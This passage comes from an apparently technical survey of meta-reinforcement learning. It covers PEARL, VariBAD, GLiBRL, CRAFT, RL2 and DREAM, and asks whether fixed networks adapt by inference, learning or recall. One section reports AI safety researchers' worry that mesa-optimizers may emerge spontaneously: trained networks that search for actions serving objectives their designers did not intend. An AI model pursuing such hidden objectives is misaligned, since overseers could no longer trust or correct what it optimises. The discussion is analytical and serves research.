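*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019) introduced PEARL, which needs no task descriptions. The training program only has to keep each task's data separate. PEARL represents a task by a short list of numbers, $z$, and learns during training what they should encode.

An encoder reads each transition $c_n$ separately. A transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The encoder turns it into a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution $\Psi_\phi(z \mid c_n)$, and the product of these gives the belief about $z$:

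$$q_\phi(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \Psi_\phi(z \mid c_n).$$

For instance, if two transitions give Gaussians with means 1 and 3 and variance 1 each, their product has mean 2 and variance 0.5. The belief narrows as transitions accumulate and does not depend on their order.

The encoder minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the error of the critic, a network that predicts the return from a state, an action and $z$. Reducing this error makes $z$ carry information about the task that helps to predict returns. The second is a penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\phi(z \mid c) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I))$, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the belief $q_\phi(z \mid c)$ differs from a standard Gaussian prior. The penalty helps keep the encoder from storing details of the training tasks that the critic does not need. Rakelly and colleagues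 also tried training the encoder to predict states and rewards, or to maximise the policy's returns, but the critic's error worked better.

PEARL's main advantage is that it needs much less training data. The policy treats $z$ as part of the state, so the policy and critic can learn from old transitions in a replay buffer, whereas RL$^2$ and MAML normally discard their data after each update. The encoder still needs recent data, because after training its input comes from the current policy. When Rakelly and colleagues gave it transitions from the whole buffer, performance dropped significantly. On six benchmarks with simulated walking robots, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than earlier methods, and it achieved a 50–100% higher final return on five of them.

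In a new task, the agent draws $z$ from the prior and follows the corresponding policy for a whole episode. It then adds the new transitions to its record, updates the belief and draws again. PEARL is thus a learned form of Thompson sampling. Hoppmann and Scholz note that keeping the policy's weights fixed during this process is a design choice, not a requirement of the method. The randomness in $z$ matters when rewards are sparse. A version of PEARL that used a single estimate of $z$ instead of a distribution failed to solve a navigation task where the agent received a reward only near a hidden goal.

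### Giving the policy the whole belief

VariBAD learns its own task code too, here called $m$, but it trains the code by prediction and gives the policy the whole distribution over it. The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the record so far and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, $q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})$. A decoder with weights $\theta$ uses $m$ to predict states and rewards. The policy, with weights $\psi$, receives the current state together with the mean and variance. Zintgraf and colleagues train all three parts to maximise

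$$\mathcal{L}(\phi, \theta, \psi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\mathcal{M})}\left[ \mathcal{J}(\psi, \phi) + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{H^+} \mathrm{ELBO}_t(\phi, \theta) \right].$$

$\mathcal{J}$ is the expected return over the whole trial, which has $H^+$ steps, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction terms. ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, because the quantity is a lower limit on the log-probability that the model gives to the record. At step $t$ it is

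$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\left[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\right).$$

The first part measures how well the decoder accounts for the entire trial when $m$ comes from the belief at step $t$. It separates into one term for the starting state and two for each later step:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m) = \log p_\theta(s_0 \mid m) + \sum_{i=0}^{H^+-1} \left[ \log p_\theta(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, m) + \log p_\theta(r_i \mid s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, m) \right].$$

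The decoder predicts each new state and each reward, given the action. It does not predict the actions, because they come from the policy and are not part of the task.

The encoder receives only the past, but the decoder also has to predict the rest of the trial, which the training program has recorded. This trains the encoder to infer what past experience implies about situations the agent has not yet met. Suppose the first pull of the risky arm in the two-armed example gives 0, and it is the first pull of the trial. All later pulls of that arm in the same trial also give 0, and the decoder can predict this only if $m$ contains the information. If the agent has pulled only the safe arm, the best prediction is that the risky arm gives a reward with probability 0.3.

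The divergence term penalizes differences between the new belief and the one from the previous step, which discourages changes that do not improve the predictions. At $t = 0$ the belief is a standard Gaussian. Because the objective contains an ELBO term for every $t$, the encoder learns to give a useful belief after any amount of experience.

Zintgraf and colleagues found that they usually did not need to train the encoder on the policy's returns, so they optimise the policy separately from the encoder and decoder. This speeds up training and removes the need to balance the losses. After training, the agent no longer uses the decoder and takes no gradient steps. Without the decoder, its loss and the randomness in $m$, VariBAD would be the same as RL$^2$.

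### Searching for a hidden goal

The small grid in which Zintgraf and colleagues compared Bayes-optimal search with Thompson sampling also shows what VariBAD gains from using the full belief. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 25-square grid, and the goal is in a random square away from the start. The agent receives 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. Each episode lasts 15 steps, after which the agent goes back to the start and the goal stays in place. VariBAD is trained to maximise the return over four episodes.

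An agent that acts on a sampled goal has no reason to prefer a route through unchecked squares, because the sample contains no information about them. A policy that receives the belief can plan a route through many of the squares that might still contain the goal. VariBAD learns to search in this way. Its decoder predicts no reward in squares the agent has visited, and the agent explores the remaining ones until it finds the goal. The variance of the task code then falls almost to zero. From the third episode on, VariBAD does as well as an agent that knows where the goal is. The exact Bayes-optimal agent reaches that level one episode earlier.

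Humplik and colleagues found the same difference when they compared their agent with PEARL. The goal was somewhere on a semicircle, and the agent received a reward only when it was close to the goal. Their agent searched as much of the semicircle as it could in each episode and did not return to parts it had already searched. PEARL tried one point per episode. With ten equally likely points, an agent that checks one new point per episode would need 5.5 episodes on average to find the goal, compared with 1.5 for an agent that checks five.

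The designs also differ in how quickly they adapt on simulated robots. Zintgraf and colleagues used tasks in which a robot must find out which way or how fast to run, or must walk with altered physical properties. Only VariBAD and RL$^2$ adapted within a single episode. VariBAD performed almost as well as a policy that was given the task, while RL$^2$ did less well on one of the four benchmarks and trained more slowly. PEARL, which was not designed for high returns in the first episode, performed well only from the third episode on. An engineer might still prefer it where training data are hard to collect and a few poor episodes do little harm.

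### Exact updates and records without actions

Two methods from December 2025 change how the agent computes its belief. Both were tested on MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In its ML10 benchmark, the agent trains on ten tasks, such as pushing an object or opening a window, and is tested on five others, such as pulling a lever. These tasks vary far more than tasks that differ only in running speed.

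GLiBRL is the method of You and Kurniawati in which only the last, linear step depends on the task. It models the reward as a weighted sum of learned features plus noise, and the agent's belief is about the weights in this sum. Let $C$ be the matrix of features for the transitions seen so far and $\mathbf{r}$ the list of rewards. If the prior has mean $M$ and precision $\Xi$, which is higher when the belief is more certain, the new values are

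$$\Xi' = \Xi + C^{\mathsf{T}}C, \qquad M' = \Xi'^{-1}\left(\Xi M + C^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{r}\right).$$

A second model of the same form predicts the next state. GLiBRL also updates its estimate of the noise exactly.

In the two-armed example, the linear model could use a single feature that equals 1 when the agent pulls the risky arm, and the feature's unknown weight would be the arm's payoff. If the weight has a prior mean of 0.3 and a precision of 1, a first reward of 1 raises the precision to 2 and the mean to $(0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65$. After nine such rewards, the mean is 0.93. The exact belief becomes certain after one pull because it allows only two payoffs. The linear model's update is exact only under its own assumptions, which here allow any payoff.

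The exact update also gives a formula for the probability of the training data, so You and Kurniawati can train the features without a lower bound like VariBAD's. They argue that the approximations in VariBAD and PEARL often prevent the task codes from distinguishing tasks. On simulated running tasks, GLiBRL matched or beat RL$^2$, VariBAD and a transformer-based method using a tenth as many training steps, and its returns were up to 1.8 times PEARL's. It had the highest overall success rate on ML10 and on the larger ML45 benchmark. But when You and Kurniawati ranked the methods on each ML10 test task throughout training, MAML's average rank was slightly better, at 2.25 to GLiBRL's 2.50.

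CRAFT, a method by Soufi Enavati and colleagues, infers the task from states and rewards, without using the agent's actions. It is built on a transformer, a type of network that can relate any step in a sequence directly to any earlier one. One part processes the states, another processes the rewards, and a third combines the results into a Gaussian belief over a five-number task code. CRAFT trains this belief by prediction, as VariBAD does, and keeps the policy's loss from affecting it. Since CRAFT doesn't need actions, it could also learn from demonstrations that don't include them.

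The ML10 success rates below are for CRAFT, VariBAD and SDVT. SDVT extends VariBAD by describing each task as a mixture of subtasks and also training the policy on made-up mixtures.

| Method | Ten training tasks | Five test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 69% | 19% |
| CRAFT, also predicting states | 58% | 18% |
| SDVT | 66% | 24% |
| VariBAD | 45% | 10% |

CRAFT does slightly better than SDVT on the training tasks, but SDVT does better on new ones. Soufi Enavati and colleagues attribute this to SDVT's made-up mixtures. All the methods succeed far less often on new tasks than on training tasks, and none succeeds more than about 1% of the time at pulling a lever or placing an object on a shelf.

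### What the designs assume and where they fail

RL$^2$ uses returns to train both its memory and its exploration, which becomes difficult in long trials. In the hardest bandit problem of Duan and colleagues, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL$^2$ earned a reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins approximation. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it performed as well as the strategy itself. The network could therefore represent a good strategy, and the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning in the outer loop.

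MAML needs useful evidence before its first update. If the reward is sparse and none of the first episodes reaches the goal, all the returns are equal and the policy gradient gives no direction for changing the weights. However, an engineer can keep taking gradient steps in an unfamiliar task, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Training on labels requires someone to supply them, and the choice of label matters. In Numpad, Humplik and colleagues also trained the belief network to predict a task number, an expert's actions or a learned task code. All of these helped, but the full task description worked best. Even with about 600 training sequences, the agents did worse on new ones. Labels can also include details that make no difference to the best policy. To address this, *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes training an informed policy together with an encoding of the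 label to maximise the policy's return. The agent then learns to infer this encoding instead of the label.

PEARL's encoder ignores the order of transitions, which is justified if the agent observes the full state. In Numpad the agent does not observe the full state, and the order in which it visits the tiles matters. Another problem, which You and Kurniawati identify, is the way PEARL multiplies its Gaussians. If each one were the correct belief after a single transition, it would already include the prior, and the product of $N$ of them would count the prior $N$ times. The encoder therefore has to correct for $N$, but it processes one transition at a time, and the right correction changes as data accumulate. In the sparse navigation task, Rakelly and colleagues gave PEARL a dense reward during training, because learning many sparse tasks from scratch is extremely difficult.

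VariBAD has to predict everything that varies between tasks, including details that do not affect the return. Zintgraf and colleagues expect problems on tasks from outside the training distribution, because the encoder may compute the wrong belief and the policy may act poorly on beliefs unlike those it was trained on. They suggest that large errors in the decoder's predictions could be used as a sign that the agent needs further training.

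GLiBRL computes how uncertain its belief is but passes only the means to the policy, because including the uncertainty made training unstable. Its policy therefore has no direct measure of how much the agent still has to learn about the task. CRAFT leaves actions out of its belief model and assumes that states and rewards are enough to make up for them. This holds in the two-armed example, since only the safe arm gives 0.6. If the safe arm instead gave 1 on 60% of pulls and 0 on the rest, a reward of 1 could come from either arm, and a belief model without access to the actions could not determine which one had produced it.

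## Whether adaptation in a fixed network is inference, learning or recall

VariBAD and the agents that learn from task labels have a component trained to estimate the task. An RL$^2$ network has no such component, yet it also adapts while its weights stay fixed. Researchers explain this in three ways. The network may approximate Bayesian inference over the tasks it met in training. It may run its own learning algorithm, which the outer loop built into the weights. Or it may recall a stored response when it recognises a cue.

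### What each reading predicts

The two-armed example cannot distinguish between these readings. The best policy in that example is to try the risky arm once, then keep choosing it if the reward is 1 and switch to the other arm if it is 0. An agent that does this could equally be updating a belief, learning from reward, or recalling two memorised responses to two cues.

An agent that infers its task and one that has stored the response "leave after a miss" can behave differently in the noisy version, where the risky arm pays on 90% of pulls in the good task and 20% in the bad one. Suppose the good task has a prior probability of 30%, and the arm pays five times in a row and then misses once. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the good task is still 99% after the miss, so the agent that infers its task keeps pulling the arm, while the other agent switches.

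Suppose that after training the arm pays on 70% of pulls, a rate that never came up in training. An agent that infers which of the two familiar tasks it faces becomes increasingly certain that it faces the good one, and keeps expecting a payout 90% of the time. An agent with a more general learning rule, such as averaging past payouts, comes to expect one 70% of the time. The difference is one of degree, because averaging is close to Bayesian inference with a prior that allows any payout rate. The important question in practice is how far beyond its training tasks an agent can adapt.

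### Why training on many tasks should produce inference

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how a network could come to behave like a Bayesian even without task labels. The reasoning is the same as for a belief network trained on labels, except that the network predicts its next observation $x_t$ instead of the task. Among training trials with the same history $x_{<t}$, the distribution of the next observation is an average over the tasks $\theta$, weighted by the belief:

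$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})\, P(\theta \mid x_{<t}).$$

This is the Bayesian prediction. A network that learns to predict the next observation as well as possible has to match it.

In the noisy example, suppose a network only predicts whether the risky arm will pay. The first pull pays in 41% of training trials. The second pull pays in 66% of the trials where the first paid and in 24% of those where it missed. The network can learn these three numbers from the frequencies alone, and a belief update would give the same numbers. This is usually called *amortized* inference, because the network does the heavy computation once, during training. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes such a network as behaving "as if" it performed Bayesian inference.

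The argument extends to actions. After a given history, the average return that follows an action in training is that action's expected return under the belief, so a network that learns these averages and acts on them can become Bayes-optimal. Ortega and colleagues also claim that the network's memory should work as a state machine, in which each observation moves the network from one state to another and the state holds the sufficient statistics for the task.

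On this account, inference and recall are less opposed than they sound. Duff's thesis had already described the approach as compiling an optimal learning strategy offline and then loading it into an agent. The agent then applies a stored rule for updating its memory and a stored response to each memory state, without deliberating over tasks.

The theory applies to a network that has fully minimised its training loss, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The network may be too small to reach that minimum, or training may get stuck before it does. If every history needs its own response, the number of responses to learn grows exponentially with the length of the trial.

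### Comparing trained networks with optimal agents

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks for which the optimal agent could be calculated. In ten, a recurrent network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as flips of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it played two-armed bandits for 20 pulls.

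The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. In each bandit task, training removed at least 95% of the difference in reward between the network and the optimal agent. Networks trained on 20 steps also worked when run for 30. Separate training runs differed at first but converged on the same behaviour.

These results cannot be explained by a simple form of recall in which the network stores a response to each history. With two arms and two outcomes, 20 pulls can produce about a trillion different histories, and training covered only about five million trials, so the network must treat many histories alike.

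Mikulik and colleagues examined the networks' internal workings using the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first, so that both then move through matching states and produce the same outputs. The researchers trained a separate network to translate the states and tested the translation in both directions.

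When the trained network's states were translated into those of the optimal agent, the optimal agent behaved almost exactly as the network did. Translating the optimal agent's states into the network's worked less well. In two of the four bandit tasks, the reward lost was about as large as the original gap between the optimal agent and an untrained network.

Mikulik and colleagues think the network keeps more information than prediction requires. An optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because it tracks only the number of heads and tails. The trained network may be in a different state after each sequence, in which case no single network state corresponds to the optimal predictor's. Nothing in training pushes the network to merge the two states. A predictive loss may help. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal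 Belief Representation* (2025) reports that networks with added modules for predicting the future come closer to Bayes-optimal beliefs than networks trained by conventional meta-RL.

A network may not use a belief that can be decoded from its memory. In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks could already be mapped well onto those of the optimal agent. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to send every history to a different state, so a good enough decoder can recover the counts from that state. Comparing outputs is therefore the more important part of the test, and the networks' outputs matched the optimal agent's only after training.

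All 14 tasks are small enough to solve exactly. In harder tasks, the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not find it. Mikulik and colleagues leave open what kind of approximation the network would learn in those cases.

### Replacing the memory with the answer

In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) compared RL$^2$ with an agent they called RL$^1$. They erased RL$^1$'s memory between episodes but, from the second episode on, told it which task it was in. They argued that if the two agents behaved alike, what RL$^2$ carries from one episode to the next must be a belief about the task.

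In the bandit environment, one of two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. Both agents chose at random on the first of ten pulls and correctly on the other nine, for an average total reward of 9.5. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

The experiment shows that knowing the task is enough to reproduce the behaviour of RL$^2$, but it is weaker evidence about how RL$^2$ stores that knowledge. In both environments the first episode identifies the task, so the memory never has to hold an intermediate probability. The rule "repeat the action if it was rewarded, otherwise switch" would also earn 9.5 in the bandit. Mikulik and colleagues' tasks better test whether a network weighs evidence correctly, because the evidence builds up over many steps.

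The failures that Alver and Precup collected from other work are more informative. RL$^2$ does poorly when rewards are sparse, which makes sense if it needs rewards as evidence to update on. After training to walk a simulated four-legged robot forwards, it could not walk the robot backwards. A general learning algorithm should have been able to improve using the rewards for walking backwards, but an agent that can only identify familiar tasks, whether by inference or recall, would fail because walking backwards was not one of its training tasks.

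### Learning in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists have their own reasons to speak of a learned learning algorithm. According to a standard theory, the brain chemical dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal receives and the one it expected, and that signal strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. But neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also seem to track recent rewards and the values of different choices, and their activity changes much faster than connections do.

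Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed that the brain learns through the two loops of meta-RL, in which dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal network over many tasks and the network's activity then implements a second, faster learning algorithm. They tested the idea by training recurrent networks on versions of well-known animal and human experiments and then freezing the weights.

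One experiment alternates between stable periods, when reward probabilities are fixed, and volatile periods, when they change. People give more weight to the latest outcome in volatile periods, which makes sense because older outcomes soon go out of date, and the frozen network did the same. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights, so it had not simply copied the algorithm that trained it.

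In the two-step task, each of two actions usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes leads to the other action's stage, and the two stages differ in how likely they are to give a reward. Suppose an action leads to its unusual stage and a reward follows. An agent that only reinforces what it just did repeats the action, whereas an agent that uses the structure of the task switches to the other action, because that one usually leads to the rewarded stage. The network switched to the other action, although the algorithm that trained it contained no model of the task.

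A third simulation followed Harry Harlow's work with monkeys. The monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and after six choices Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. Practised monkeys needed only one choice to find out which object hid the food. Only 14 of the 50 trained networks reached this level, but they did so even with images they had never seen, which rules out recall of a response to a particular image.

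None of these results distinguishes inference from learning. Bayesian inference also gives more weight to recent outcomes in volatile periods, and the original experiment used a Bayesian model as its standard of comparison. In the two-step task, an agent can do well by keeping track of which second stage is currently better. "Learning algorithm" and "inference" describe the same behaviour here, at least as long as the new problems resemble the training problems.

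### The dispute over spontaneous emergence

In a 2020 interview, Matthew Botvinick, senior author of the prefrontal cortex paper, described how a second learning algorithm had appeared in networks that nobody had designed as meta-learners. In his view, this happens automatically and cannot be prevented if a system has memory, reinforcement learning shapes how it uses that memory, and its tasks share some structure.

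Some AI safety researchers were alarmed that learning algorithms could appear spontaneously in trained networks, because mesa-optimizers might too. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for actions that serve some objective, possibly not the one its designers intended.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic theory. In a bandit problem the agent cannot see which arm is best, so the optimal policy must depend on past rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to find policies that are close to optimal. Shah therefore expected a trained policy to explore and then settle on the best arm, and thought that seeing it do so should not change anyone's beliefs. He did not object to calling this a learned learning algorithm, but thought that "conditioning on observations" described it just as well. Good behaviour also could not show that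 the weights contain a search procedure, since a policy can behave well without one.

Others in the discussion were not fully persuaded. Experienced reinforcement learning researchers had reported the effect as a finding, and it was hard to see how a network could find its way out of unfamiliar mazes without some form of search. A sceptic answered that in a bandit, favouring whichever option had recently given the most reward would be enough. The reply was that meta-trained networks do better than such simple rules because they keep the statistics needed for Bayesian inference.

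Shah's main argument is sound, and the later results of Mikulik and colleagues fit it well. Those results also don't support the idea that search had emerged. The optimal bandit agent in their comparison picks the arm with the highest Gittins index, using indices they had calculated in advance, so a network can match this agent without looking ahead.

But the theory only describes the best policy, and training does not always produce it. Duan and colleagues' network performed worse than the Gittins strategy with 50 arms, and 36 of the 50 networks in the Harlow simulation did not reach top performance. So Botvinick's "automatically" is also too strong, because memory and varied tasks make adaptation worth learning but don't guarantee that a given network will learn it.

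### How common the conditions are

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that the conditions for emergence are the normal conditions of reinforcement learning. Conjecture, an AI safety company, lists four of them:

- The agent's observations correlate with reward.
- Its observations also correlate with its past actions.
- It has a memory that lasts over time.
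- It trains on a distribution of tasks.

Most games and robot simulations meet the first two conditions, since the agent can usually see what its actions do and which situations bring reward. Capable agents tend to have memory because many useful tasks require it, and even an agent without memory can sometimes leave marks in its surroundings and read them later. On the last condition, Conjecture points out that a "single" task is usually a family of tasks, such as a maze with a random starting point. Even a fixed maze presents different situations to an agent that acts partly at random.

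This last step is the weakest, and Conjecture itself calls it somewhat pedantic. If the agent can see where it starts, a policy without memory can handle every starting point. Task inference becomes useful only when the best action depends on something the current observation does not show. Many realistic problems meet this condition, but a random starting point alone is not enough to meet it.

Ortega and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a more surprising route, starting from a single endless stream of data. An agent with a finite number of memory states must return to at least one of them repeatedly, and the source of the data may be in a different hidden state each time. To the agent, each stretch between two returns looks like a new trial with an unknown task, so training on the stream amounts to training on many tasks. They call this spontaneous meta-learning and warn that designers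 cannot easily control what the agent learns to adapt to.

Conjecture also suggests that larger agents of this kind will probably learn to plan, because an agent could approximate the Bayesian calculation by imagining a few likely versions of its task, working out the best action in each and weighing the results. But an agent could also learn shortcuts that give a similar answer in one step, and Conjecture describes the existing evidence of learned planning as weak.

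### Benchmarks that do not require inference

Studies of how an agent infers its task should first check that it needs to. Engineers often test adaptation by randomising a simulation's physics, for example by changing masses or forces between episodes. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* that this can leave the agent very little to infer.

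They measure what they call predictive headroom. Suppose a model predicts the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and the action $a$. The headroom is the amount by which its best possible predictions would improve if it also knew the hidden parameter $\theta$:

$$I(\theta; s' \mid s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( T_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, \bar{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \right) \right].$$

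$T_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the next state when $\theta$ is known. $\bar{T}$ is the average of these probabilities over $\theta$, with each value weighted by how likely it is given the current state and action. If the headroom is zero, remembering earlier steps cannot improve the prediction of the next state.

Smirnov and colleagues calculated the headroom for agents that move at random in three simulations. In Wind, a hidden wind pushes the agent across a grid. In Resistance, each action fails with a hidden probability. In Attractor, a hidden corner pulls on a moving point. The table compares the headroom with the difference that $\theta$ would make if the current state contained no information about it.

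| Simulation | Difference over a fixed set of states | Difference at the states visited | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Headroom is low in all three, but for different reasons. In Resistance, the hidden probability has little effect on the next state. In Wind, the effect is large, but the agent drifts downwind, so its position already shows the wind's direction. Once it reaches a wall, the wind can't push it any further in that direction. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random place every two steps, which removed most of these clues, the headroom in Wind rose from 0.078 to 0.723. In Attractor, moving the point without changing its velocity had only a small effect, because the velocity still contained evidence about the corner.

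The same can happen in the two-armed example. If a screen showed the number of pulls so far and the total winnings, a policy without memory could determine from these whether the risky arm had paid, and would earn the Bayes-optimal 6.78. Such a policy still responds to evidence about its task, but the screen stores that evidence.

Smirnov and colleagues trained no policies, so their figures measure prediction, not reward. In Resistance, though, a failed action leaves the agent where it was, so the shortest route to the goal is best whatever the failure rate. An agent can therefore solve this benchmark perfectly without inferring anything.

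A simple control is to train a standard agent on the same tasks. If it does as well as the agent with memory, success on the benchmark is no evidence that either agent combines information from earlier steps. The prediction and bandit tasks of Mikulik and colleagues pass a similar check, because networks that could see only the last few steps did much worse.

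## Exploring to find out which task and which rewards are present

An agent can infer its task only from what it experiences, so it has to act in ways that produce evidence. In the two-armed example, one pull of the risky arm is enough. In larger tasks, the agent may need to take a long series of deliberate actions to get the evidence. Training often fails to teach an agent to take these actions, even when its network could represent the right strategy.

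### What there is to discover

An agent may have to find out where a reward is, what earns reward, or which tasks are possible at all. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid world for each of the first two cases. In Empty Rooms, the agent has to find a single invisible goal, which stays in place during a trial and moves between trials. In Random ABC, it has to find out how much reward each of three objects, A, B and C, gives. The program draws new values for each trial, from −1 to 1 for A, −0.5 to 0 for B, and 0 to 0.5 for C. A good strategy is to try A and C, return to the better one in every later episode, and avoid B.

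In both cases the agent is uncertain about the reward function, and a Bayesian agent would handle them with the same update. But it could not discover a task that training gave a probability of zero, because no evidence can raise that probability. An agent that explores in a way suited to the training tasks may also never collect the evidence it needs. If a later task made B worth 1, an agent that had learned to avoid B would not discover its value.

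A neural network may not rule out unfamiliar tasks so strictly, but its behaviour in them is hard to predict. Hoppmann and Scholz report that VariBAD's total reward on simulated robot tasks from outside its training distribution varied between −100 and −300, while TrMRL, a transformer-based agent, stayed at about −100. A designer can include more kinds of task in training, but the training distribution will still leave some out.

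### The robot in a new kitchen

Suppose a robot has one episode to look around an unfamiliar kitchen and must then cook. Only the cooking counts towards its return, so $K = 1$. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* to explain why an agent like RL$^2$ may never learn to explore.

Opening the cupboards is good exploration because the robot finds out where the ingredients are. However, it gets a reward only for a finished meal. Early in training it cannot cook, so it gets no reward even if it has found every ingredient, and the updates do not reinforce opening the cupboards. If it leaves them shut, it has no ingredients to practise with and cannot learn to cook. Liu and colleagues call this the coupling problem. The updates can even make exploration worse, because a low return after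 an informative first episode makes such episodes less likely.

The problem also appears in a much simpler setting, where the agent takes one action to explore and then one to earn reward. Suppose there are eight actions. In each task, one of them gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. During exploration, one action reveals the task and the others reveal nothing. At first the agent does not know how to use this information, so it chooses its second action at random and earns 1/8 on average whatever it did first, which gives it no reason yet to prefer the revealing action. If the agent happens to prefer another action and tries a random one in 10% of trials, it takes the revealing action about once in 80 trials. It has to learn the right response to each task from these few trials.

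### Separate objectives for exploring and earning

DREAM, the method of Liu and colleagues, breaks this circle by telling one policy the answer during training. Each training task has an identifying number $\mu$, and an encoder turns this number into a code $z$. An exploitation policy, whose job is to earn reward, receives $z$ and therefore does not have to wait for good exploration. The encoder and this policy learn together to maximise

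$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu, z}\left[V(z;\mu)\right] - \lambda\, I(z;\mu).$$

$V(z;\mu)$ is the expected return in task $\mu$ when the policy receives $z$. The mutual information $I(z;\mu)$ measures how much information $z$ carries about the task, and it is subtracted as a penalty with weight $\lambda$. This penalty removes details from $z$ that do not raise the return. In the kitchen, $z$ should contain the locations of the ingredients but not the colour of the walls.

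A second policy learns to explore. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t^{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log q(z \mid \tau_{:t+1}) - \log q(z \mid \tau_{:t})\right] - c,$$

where $q$ is a decoder that estimates $z$ from the record of the exploration so far, and $c$ is a small cost per step. The reward is high if the latest step made the correct code more probable. Suppose there are four equally likely codes and opening a cupboard reveals the right one. The robot then receives $\log 1 - \log \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 1.39$, minus $c$. If it opens the same cupboard again, it learns nothing new and only pays $c$. It gets this reward immediately, whether or not it can cook.

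After training, the agent explores for one episode, the decoder turns the record of that episode into a code $z$, and the exploitation policy acts on $z$. Humplik and colleagues also used task labels in training, but their policy still learned how to explore from the returns it earned later, so the labels did not remove the coupling problem. DREAM's exploration reward is also closer to the value of information than a bonus for any surprising observation, since $z$ should contain only information that helps the agent earn reward.

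Liu and colleagues prove that if both objectives reach their optimum, the agent collects as much reward after exploring as an agent that was told its task. The proof assumes sufficiently flexible networks and an exploration episode in which the agent can reach everything it needs to see. In their analysis of the simpler setting with $H$ steps of exploration, the number of samples that RL$^2$ needs, divided by the number DREAM needs, grows at least in proportion to $|\mathcal{A}|^H |\mathcal{M}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal{M}|$ the number of tasks. With eight actions, each further step of exploration multiplies this expression by eight.

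### Reading the sign

The hardest test of DREAM is a simulated 3D room, which the agent sees as images of 80 by 60 pixels. The agent's instruction is to fetch either a key or a block, and a sign shows whether the object should be blue, red or green. The correct object gives a reward of 1, a wrong one gives −1, and everything else gives 0. The sign is behind a barrier, so the agent has to walk around it to read the sign.

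DREAM was the only method that learned to read the sign, and it earned close to the highest possible return. VariBAD and two other agents that learned exploration from later returns stayed away from all the objects and earned about 0. Without reading the sign, this is the best they can do, because a guess at the colour is right one time in three and so returns $\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$ on average. Thompson sampling fails here even with an exact belief, for the same reason that it never pulled the arm with the light in the earlier bandit example.

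In this room the agent learns which reward function applies without having to collect a reward first. Stanford AI Lab describes a version in which the agent observes no rewards during exploration or at any point after training. DREAM still solved the task, while the other methods failed even when they could observe rewards during exploration. Stanford AI Lab also argues that the usual form of meta-RL makes agents infer things that people could tell them. If a robot has to infer from rewards that its owner wants pizza, it can find out only by cooking one. If the owner tells it, the robot can explore to find the ingredients instead.

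The penalty on $z$ matters when a task contains distractions. In one grid world, coloured buses lead to possible goals and grey buses lead to places that are never useful. With the penalty, DREAM learned to ride only the coloured buses. Without it, DREAM wasted its exploration on the grey ones and earned little reward. In another grid world, three fridges each contained one of four ingredients, and DREAM did almost as well as possible on a combination that was not in its training set. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because the other 63 of the 64 possible combinations were in the training set.

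DREAM needs someone to give each training task a number, and it does not count reward lost during exploration. Its exploitation policy carries no memory between episodes, so it cannot use later episodes to correct a mistake made during exploration.

### How total reward can discourage exploration

DREAM doesn't count the reward from its exploration episode, but many agents have to earn reward from the first step. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) describe how such agents can get stuck when exploration lowers immediate reward and raises total reward only if the agent reliably uses what it finds.

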